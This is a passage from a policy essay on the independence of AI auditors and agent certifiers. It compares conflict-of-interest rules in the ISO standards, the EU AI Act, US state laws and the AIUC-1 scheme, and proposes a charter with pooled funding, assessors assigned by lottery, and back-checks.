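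Desai warns that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls it reviews, and also praises the new certification from the AICPA and AIUC as a promising step. AIUC helps its clients close gaps in their controls before it tests them. Without an agreed definition, people can disagree about whether that help counts as design.

### International and European rules

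The international standards for certification bodies are stricter about consulting than most of the new American laws. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a body that certifies products may not design or make what it certifies, or sell consulting to its clients. Someone who did not take part in the evaluation must decide whether to issue the certificate. People from outside the body must also check its impartiality, with no single interest dominating. If management ignores their advice, they may go to the authorities or the accreditation body.

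ISO/IEC 42006, which covers bodies that certify how companies manage AI, builds on a similar general standard. Under that standard, a recognized precaution is for staff to wait two years after advising a client before auditing it. Both standards allow the client to pay the certification body, and neither limits the share of its income that the body may earn from one client. The body is expected to identify and manage the resulting threats to its independence, which leaves much to its judgment and that of the accreditation body.

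The EU's AI Act relies on outside assessors, called notified bodies, for a fairly narrow group of high-risk systems, mainly some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Most providers of other high-risk systems assess their own systems. A notified body must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. It must not do consulting work that conflicts with its role.

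Providers usually choose their notified body, as the maker of the faulty PIP breast implants did, but a public authority assesses biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities. To make it harder for providers to seek out a lenient assessor, the EU requires them to declare that they have not made the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies must also tell one another about certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw.

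These requirements have had little testing in practice. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028.

### Equity, revenue and former employees

Brundage and colleagues propose the most detailed rules on financial interests. The lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the AI company, and everyone else on the audit should disclose any they have. A total ban would exclude many of the best-qualified people, since AI experts often own shares in companies they used to work for and may be unable to sell them quickly if the company is private. Shares held through an index fund are harder to classify, and they leave the details for later. Guidance by Stosz and colleagues (2025), which Kalkar and colleagues endorse, is stricter about direct holdings. It would bar people from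 evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own equity in it.

An audit firm should also avoid earning so much of its revenue from one client that a reasonable person could see a threat to its independence. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm that earned equal fees from each client would need at least ten clients to meet a 10% limit and seven to meet a 15% limit. There are so few leading AI developers that a firm specializing in auditing them could hardly comply, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold.

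A low revenue limit would favor large firms with many other customers. Accenture, for example, would pass easily even though it sells Anthropic's products. The rules therefore also have to limit an assessor's other business with the client. Brundage and colleagues recommend a strict boundary between auditing and consulting.

Brundage and colleagues are more flexible about former employees. If a long cooling-off period would leave too few experts, someone who recently left an AI company could work on a narrow technical part of the audit under a lead auditor from elsewhere. The lead auditor might then be in charge in name only, while the former employee does the real work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

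According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluations of advanced AI, bars payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts such as financial dependence, and lets them choose their methods. Most conflict-of-interest rules lack that last protection, which matters because an evaluator with no financial ties can still produce a misleadingly good report if the developer picks the tests.

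### Britain's decision to start with people

Britain's government considered three ways to improve the quality of outside assessors. Professional certification tests individuals, process certification checks a method of assessment, and accreditation approves whole firms. The government chose to start with professional certification because the other two need settled methods and standards to check against, and AI assessment has few.

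This is a reasonable order, and research on factory audits suggests that better-trained auditors find more problems. But qualified auditors still need clients, so professional certification protects their independence only if it comes with an enforceable code of conduct. Even then, an auditor may have to choose between following the code and keeping the contract.

The government also had a commercial aim. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and predicted that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Growth could make auditors less dependent on any one client, but it could also bring in firms that compete by being lenient, so market size is a poor measure of success. The roadmap dates from Keir Starmer's government,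 which left office in 2026.

### Gaps common to most of the texts

The table compares four sets of rules.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Connecticut pilot | EU notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The assessed company may pay, but not for a particular result | The auditee may pay reasonable compensation | Not specified | Usually the provider |
| Who selects | The company | The auditee, from registered auditors | The company, from up to five IVOs | Usually the provider |
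| Financial ties | Must not affect judgment; IVOs report relevant funding changes yearly | None that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Each IVO proposes its own policy | Independent of the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest |
| Consulting | No specific ban | No auditing of one's own work | No specific ban | None that conflicts with the role |
| Staff movement | No specific rule | No job talks during the audit; 12-month wait for some former employees | No specific rule | No fixed waiting period |
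| Publication | IVOs report their methods, not each result | The auditee gets the report | Participation must be "transparent to the public" | Notified bodies tell one another about refusals |
| Loss of approval | Procedures due by 2028 | Removal after notice and a chance to respond; accountants go to their own board | Possible after a verified model causes harm | Authorities can restrict, suspend or withdraw it |

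Brundage and colleagues note that the usual ban on payment for results leaves the largest incentive in place, which is the hope of future work or access. Pooled funds could address this if someone other than the client also chose the auditor, but none of the state laws creates such a fund.

The American laws also do little to expose a company that hides a bad result. Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must describe any important evidence the auditor could not get and any part of the agreed scope it did not assess. This would be very useful to customers, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the auditee. A company that dislikes the report could hire another registered auditor and show customers only the second report. California could detect this more easily if it required auditors to notify the state whenever they began or finished an audit.

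Neither California nor Connecticut requires routine back-checks. Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate an auditor after someone reports a violation. A lenient audit is unlikely to produce a complaint, because the client is pleased and its customers have not seen the report. An employee of the audit firm is the most likely person to complain, and AB 1405 prohibits the firm from retaliating.

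## Applying the evidence to organizations that certify AI agents

Most of the new legal duties apply to AI developers and their models. But a business that buys an AI agent to handle refunds needs to know whether that particular agent is safe with the tools and data it will have. A certifier could tell the business this, but agents are unusually hard to certify.

### A product that keeps changing

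What an agent can do depends on its tools. An agent that reads invoices might leak them, but if the vendor also gives it access to a bank account, it can lose the customer's money. Kalkar and colleagues therefore argue that a finding should cover one version of an agent in one setting, with its tools, users and data written down. It should not carry over automatically to another customer or use.

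In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser observes that the AIUC-1 standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to submit. A vendor could submit a cautious version with few tools and display the certificate next to a more powerful version. Zeltser advises buyers to ask exactly which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered.

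Agents also behave differently on every run, as Sensiba notes, so passing a test once proves little. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one run out of 1,000. A hundred test runs would miss it about 90% of the time, and 3,000 runs would still miss it about 5% of the time. AIUC-1 certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios, according to Fieldguide. That is a reasonable number, but running 3,000 different scenarios once each may still miss a rare failure in any of them.

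Agents change after they are certified. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading AI labs release a new model about every two months on average, while AIUC retests certified agents every quarter. A vendor that adopted a new model every two months would use six versions a year, and the four retests could miss two of them.

Frequent retesting is the right response, but it gives the auditor more future income to lose if the client leaves. Suppose the client in the earlier worked example also bought four retests a year, each bringing the auditor $5,000 in profit. An honest report that lost the client would then cost the auditor $300,000 instead of $200,000. If the auditor's other clients also bought retests, the expected penalty for leniency would rise from $100,000 to $150,000. The auditor's expected net gain from leniency would therefore also rise from $100,000 to $150,000. Retests by a different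 firm would make leniency less profitable, because each one could expose the first firm's mistakes.

### Who controls AIUC-1

AIUC does several jobs that other schemes divide among separate organizations. The table compares AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a security report issued by accountants. The AICPA paired the two in October 2026.

| | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | AIUC, with outside collaborators | The AICPA |
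| Who approves auditors | AIUC | State boards license the accountants |
| Who does the assessment | AIUC tests the agent; an audit firm reviews the evidence | An independent accounting firm |
| Who issues the result | AIUC issues a certificate | The accounting firm signs a report |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The vendor | The company under examination |
| Who sells insurance | AIUC | Insurance is not part of the scheme |
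| Who can change the rules | AIUC, which updates them quarterly | The AICPA, which consults the public |

The auditors' own accounts support this. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for example, limits BSI's part to an audit of "operational controls", such as policies and processes. In February Schellman (2026) listed "certification guidance" among its services, although it also says it does not advise clients. Both can be true if the guidance only explains what the standard requires.

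AIUC checks the audit firms it approves. Coalfire received provisional accreditation in May (Coalfire, 2026), and Sensiba says its own provisional accreditation will become full once it completes a witness audit, in which an observer watches the firm at work. A witness audit is a sensible test of competence, but AIUC needs auditors to sell certificates, so it has a commercial reason to approve them that an outside accreditation body would not have.

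Outsiders influence the standard. AIUC developed it with organizations including MITRE, a nonprofit research group, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. A consortium of corporate security leaders also backs it. Schellman put their number at more than 60 in February, and KPMG, which has had one of its own AI products certified, later put it at more than 250. These leaders have good reason to want strict tests if their companies buy agents, but they advise AIUC and do not own the standard.

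AIUC's investors are another possible source of influence. Fortune (2025) reported that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, invested in AIUC's $15 million first funding round. An individual's stake in such a round is usually small, and Mann's investment is not evidence that AIUC favors agents built on Anthropic's models. A certifier should still disclose such investments, because vendors that build on competing models would want to know about them.

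AIUC-1 is paired with SOC 2, but the two standards change their rules in different ways. Licensed accountants use the SOC 2 criteria to assess an organization's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA is revising those criteria and will take public comments until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). AIUC-1 changes every quarter, which suits agents better but gives outsiders less time to object.

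A certifier could consult publicly on what agents must withstand, then change the test scenarios quickly and keep them secret. Publishing the scenarios months ahead would let vendors train their agents to pass them.

Bramwell reports that the partners call their joint offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Accountants are bound by a professional code and can lose their licenses, which should discourage outright fraud. But clients choose and pay their auditors under both schemes, so auditors in the combined scheme still have an interest in being rehired. The partnership would do more for independence if the AICPA took over approving AIUC-1 auditors, though many of those auditors would be its own members.

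### Licensed verifiers that compete

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets". Governments would set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a similar system of "private governance", which Fathom turned into model legislation.

The case for this design is that legislators understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and fixed rules go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to find better and cheaper tests. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from LawAI, a research institute on AI law, sets out this reasoning but objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Competition could then reward leniency, as it did among New York's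 car inspection garages.

Hadfield answers that the government holds each private regulator to the required outcomes. This works if bad outcomes are common enough to show which regulators are doing poorly. Suppose a strict regulator's clients each have a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, and a lenient regulator's clients each have a 2% chance. If each regulator has ten clients, the lenient one has a 36% chance of no accidents in five years, and the strict one has a 39% chance of at least one. A government that judged them by accidents alone would often revoke the wrong license. It would also need to inspect the regulators' work, which takes some of the expertise the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

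### A compulsory fund that assigns assessors

Kalkar and colleagues propose a legal requirement for AI companies to pay into a pooled fund, whose administrator would select and pay the assessors. A separate part of the same organization would decide which assessors qualify. Neither the companies nor the assessors would help govern the fund.

Assessors would bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation. The administrator would first reject plans that fell short on expertise or security and only then compare costs, which limits the temptation to hire the cheapest. A company could object to its assigned assessor because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick another. Assessors would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures. A reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither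 the companies nor the original assessors could veto.

This design comes closest to the package that worked in Gujarat, although it uses bids or rotation instead of the trial's lottery. It also depends on a fund administrator, bodies to certify evaluators and institutions to validate their methods, none of which exist yet, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge.

A single fund would also attract attempts to capture it, because whoever controlled it could reward assessors for pleasing a minister as easily as for pleasing a company, and assessors would have no other customer. The administrator would sit inside the body that approves assessors, so anyone who captured that body might gain influence over both the fund and the approvals. The Securities and Exchange Commission's hold over the US audit regulator shows that a compulsory levy doesn't prevent this kind of control. Fixed terms and published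 assignment rules would help, and a lottery would leave the administrator less discretion to abuse than bidding would.

### Insurance instead of chosen auditors

LawAI would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, so insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. An auditor that misses a flaw may lose its reputation years later, whereas an insurer has to pay the claim. Developers could still look for a lenient insurer, but leniency would cost that insurer money.

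AIUC's founders defend their own business in much the same way, so it matters how much of the loss the insurer keeps. Suppose AIUC earned $50,000 a year from certifying an agent with a flaw that adds a 2% yearly chance of a $5 million claim. The expected cost is $100,000 a year, so AIUC would lose money by certifying the agent if it bore all of that cost. If it passed 80% of its losses to other insurers, its expected cost would fall to $20,000 and certifying the agent would be profitable. With these invented figures, AIUC would have to keep at least half of the risk before its insurance business made it stricter.

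An insurer can also charge more for a dangerous agent without making it safer. That may be acceptable when the agent mishandles refunds and the customer gets compensation. It is inadequate for a catastrophe, because the insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. If an accident caused $5 billion in damage and the policy paid at most $100 million, the insurer would cover only 2% of the damage. Insurers also have little reason to prevent harm that victims cannot trace to the agent, such as an unfair rejection that a job applicant never learns about.

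Insurance therefore suits frequent, measurable losses best. It could work alongside assigned assessors, provided the insurer did not also issue the certificate.

### A worked charter

To see how these ideas might fit together, suppose a nonprofit council owns a label for AI agents and has 100 vendors as members. It does not audit, give advice or sell insurance. An outside accreditation body approves 12 assessment firms, and the council's fund pays for that work.

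Each vendor pays a yearly levy of $10,000 plus 0.6% of its revenue from certified agents. No vendor may supply more than 10% of the council's $8 million budget, so the levy is capped at $800,000.

| Vendor | Number | Agent revenue, each | Cost of yearly audit and retests, each | Levy, each | Total levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80 | $2 million | $30,000 | $22,000 | $1.76 million |
| Mid-sized | 16 | $30 million | $100,000 | $190,000 | $3.04 million |
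| Large | 4 | $1 billion or more | $400,000 | $800,000 | $3.2 million |

Audits and retests cost $5.6 million. Back-checks take about $1.1 million, and the remaining $1.3 million pays for accreditation, training, publication, appeals and staff.

The rest of the charter appears below, with the basis for each choice. "Judgment" means that no study or case history settles the point.

| Feature | Rule | Basis |
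|---|---|---|
| Payment | A pooled fund pays assessors fixed fees | The Gujarat trial, which tested it as part of a package |
| Limit on one payer | 10% of the budget | Judgment, borrowed from limits on audit firms' income |
| Choice of assessor | A lottery among qualified firms without conflicts | The Gujarat trial, as part of the package |
| Length of assignment | Two years, which the vendor can neither shorten nor extend | Judgment; studies of long relationships are only correlations |
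| Back-checks | All four large agents and one in six of the others every year | The trial supports back-checks; the extra attention to large vendors is judgment |
| Board | Six public members, three from vendors and two from customers | Judgment; the case histories are weak |
| Votes on the standard | No group can block a stricter rule alone | FSC voting records; the exact thresholds are judgment |
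| Staff movement | A 12-month wait between the council or its assessors and any vendor they oversaw, in both directions | The leak to KPMG shows the danger; the length is judgment |
| Publication | A public register of every assessment, including abandoned ones | Economic models of shopping for ratings |
| Appeal | An outside panel hears vendors, customers and other affected people | Case histories; the design is judgment |

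Under the assignment rule, retesting no longer gives the vendor leverage over its assessor, because the assessor cannot get a third year by staying on good terms with the vendor. Assessors may not sell anything else to a vendor during the assignment or in the year before or after it. Without that restriction, a large developer could reward a lenient assessor with a consulting contract.

Back-checkers rerun the tests on a stored copy of the agent, add some the vendor has never seen, and charge half the price of the original audit. Agents vary from run to run, so the back-checkers compare failure rates. If the assessor reported two dangerous failures in 3,000 runs and the back-check found four, chance could explain the difference, but if it found 30, the assessor would have to explain why. The charter leaves out Gujarat's accuracy bonuses at first, since differences between tests may be small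 and the bonuses might reward luck.

The rate of back-checks should depend on what an assessor stands to lose. The 12 firms share $5.6 million of work a year. If they keep a fifth of it as profit, a firm expelled from the scheme would lose about $467,000 over five years. If a back-check exposes a false report 80% of the time, an assessor that lies for a small or mid-sized vendor has a total chance of exposure of about 13%, and so an expected penalty of about $62,000. That is nearly three times a small vendor's whole levy, so few small vendors would find it worth paying an assessor enough to lie. For a large developer's assessor, the expected penalty is about $373,000, but the developer could easily afford to pay more than that. The ban on other business is therefore at least as important for large developers as the back-check.

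Kalkar and colleagues suggest another check, modeled on forensic laboratories, where examiners may unknowingly receive a test case. The council could ask a cooperative vendor to submit an agent with known flaws and see whether the assessor found them. A few such tests a year would cost little and would measure honest mistakes as well as lies.

The board's public members have a majority without the chief executive's vote, unlike those at the brokerage regulator FINRA. A university, a consumer organization and a standards institute appoint the panel that chooses these members, and vendors have no say in the choice. Public members might still defer to the vendors' technical knowledge, so the council gives them their own staff and lets them order a back-check.

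Three chambers, representing vendors, customers and public-interest groups, vote on changes to the standard, and each has a third of the total vote. A stricter rule needs 55% of the total and a majority in any two chambers. If every vendor voted no, the rule would still pass with an average of 82.5% support in the other two chambers. A weaker rule must also win a majority in the public-interest chamber, so vendors and customers can't lower the standard without its support.

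Under these thresholds, all six motions that the FSC's economic chamber alone defeated in 2017 and 2022, including the one on mandatory traceability, would have passed. The 2022 motion on the culture at headquarters, which got 52% of the vote, would still have failed. Members might have bargained or voted differently under other rules, so this shows only that the thresholds are not impossibly high.

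Vendors could reasonably complain that the standard would be easier to tighten than to relax. The charter therefore lets the appeal panel suspend a requirement if a vendor shows that the requirement no longer tests anything useful. A technical committee with no vendor employees updates the tests every quarter, within limits members have voted for, because a vote of all members would be too slow.

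The register lists the version, tools and uses that an assessment covered, and what the assessor could not examine. Security details may be left out of the register, but the council receives the full report. An entry appears when an assessment begins, so there is a public record even if the vendor withdraws after an unfavorable draft report. The appeal panel can also order the council to look into a complaint it has ignored, which avoids the gap in federal oversight of FINRA.

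### If the largest developer threatens to leave

One of the four large developers might threaten to quit over a draft finding. If it left, the council would lose $800,000 in income but save $600,000 on that developer's audit and back-check, leaving a gap of $200,000, or 2.5% of its budget. If all four left, the council could close the $800,000 gap by raising the rate on the remaining vendors from 0.6% to 0.725% of revenue. A small vendor's levy would rise from $22,000 to $24,500 and a mid-sized vendor's from $190,000 to $227,500. A $2 million reserve from a founding donor would give the council two and a half years to make that change.

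The cap on any one payer therefore works, but a developer has other leverage. Many smaller vendors build their agents on a large developer's model, and only the developer holds the records of how it trained and tested that model. If it stopped cooperating, assessors would know less about dozens of agents whose vendors had done nothing wrong. Kalkar and colleagues would let assessors report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that withholding records couldn't lead to a pass. That report would be accurate, but the smaller vendors would suffer for their supplier's decision, and many would urge the council to give in to the developer.

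The charter can weaken developers' threats to quit by requiring them to sign a separate agreement to supply model records for two years after they leave. It can also require council staff to record any such threat and report it to the public board members. This rule would discourage casual threats and preserve evidence of capture that would usually stay in private messages.

A famous company can still take its agents to a more lenient certifier, and whether it does depends on its customers. If large buyers accept either certificate, the council will lose members to its competitor or have to weaken its rules, even if its finances are sound.

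### Too few experts

A lottery among 12 firms works for ordinary agents, but perhaps only three of the firms could assess the most powerful ones. One of those three might be excluded because it employs the developer's former staff. Of the other two, one would do the audit and the other the back-check. They would swap roles after two years, and each would know that its competitor was about to judge its work. American accountants reviewed one another in a similar way before Enron, and the arrangement inspired little confidence.

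The council should therefore hire back-checkers for large agents from universities or government institutes that do not compete for audits, as the Gujarat researchers hired theirs from engineering colleges. It can also divide the work so that the few specialists spend their time attacking the agent itself, while other firms do the checks that many can do, such as who approves an agent's access to a bank account. Kalkar and colleagues propose approving assessors for particular kinds of work and letting several form a team, with one accountable for the result.

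Better pay would bring in more assessors, but not quickly. The council could spend part of its budget on training and on grants to new firms, keeping those grants separate from decisions about who qualifies. Until the pool of assessors grows, the council should certify fewer of the most powerful agents. A waiting list would annoy vendors, and some might seek a different label, but a certificate from an unqualified assessor would be worse than none, since customers would rely on it.

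### What small vendors would pay

A small vendor's levy of $22,000 is 1.1% of its agent revenue, while a developer earning $1 billion pays 0.08%. The cap that keeps the council from depending on large companies also makes the levy regressive. If levies were proportional to audit costs, a small vendor would owe about $43,000, a mid-sized one $143,000 and a large one $571,000. Small vendors therefore pay only about half their share. Mid-sized vendors pay $47,000 more than theirs and have no famous brand to protect them, so they may be the first to leave.

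The $10,000 base fee would burden startups most. A vendor with $200,000 in revenue would owe $11,200 in total, or 5.6% of its revenue. Waiving the base fee for ten such vendors would cost the council $100,000 a year, or 1.25% of its budget, which seems a reasonable price for keeping the market open. Preparation is harder to subsidize, because an assessment can take weeks and a company with five employees may not have anyone to spare.

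The council could reduce that burden by matching each assessment to the agent's risk. An agent that drafts emails for a person to check may need only a short automated test, while one that rejects job applicants needs a full assessment even if its vendor is tiny. Assessors could also examine a widely used model once and share the results with every vendor that builds on it. They would still have to test each agent with its own tools, because an agent built on a safe model can still be unsafe.

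### What a voluntary scheme can do now

Companies already pay into common funds, though no law requires it. Kalkar and colleagues describe the International Accord, a garment factory safety agreement whose member brands pay fees on a sliding scale. Carmakers help fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, while separate committees review its research. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about Meta's content decisions. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board still depends on Meta to add more. A voluntary fund can keep an angry sponsor from cutting off assessors' money this year, but the sponsor may still lose interest and stop contributing later.

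AIUC could adopt much of the charter through its contracts, because it owns the label and can decide who may use it. At least seven firms now audit against AIUC-1 or have approval to do so, which is enough for AIUC to begin assigning auditors to vendors by lottery. AIUC could let an outside accreditation body approve auditors, and have one firm fix an agent's gaps and another test the result. It could also disclose how much of its insurance risk it keeps. The Cloud Security Alliance has added AIUC-1 to its STAR Registry, which would be a good place to list the exact scope of each certificate and every assessment a vendor abandoned.

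These steps would make the certificate less attractive to vendors that want an easy audit, so AIUC would probably need support from buyers, which its consortium could provide. If even 50 of those 250 security leaders told vendors that they would accept only certificates from assigned auditors, a vendor that chose a friendly auditor would lose sales. The buyers would benefit too, because they suffer when a certified agent fails.

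A voluntary scheme can't force a developer to join, hand over records about a model it supplies to others, or answer questions under oath. Legislators would have to provide those powers, which they could do without designing a new certifier. They could require assessments for high-risk agents and recognize only schemes in which someone other than the vendor chooses the assessor.
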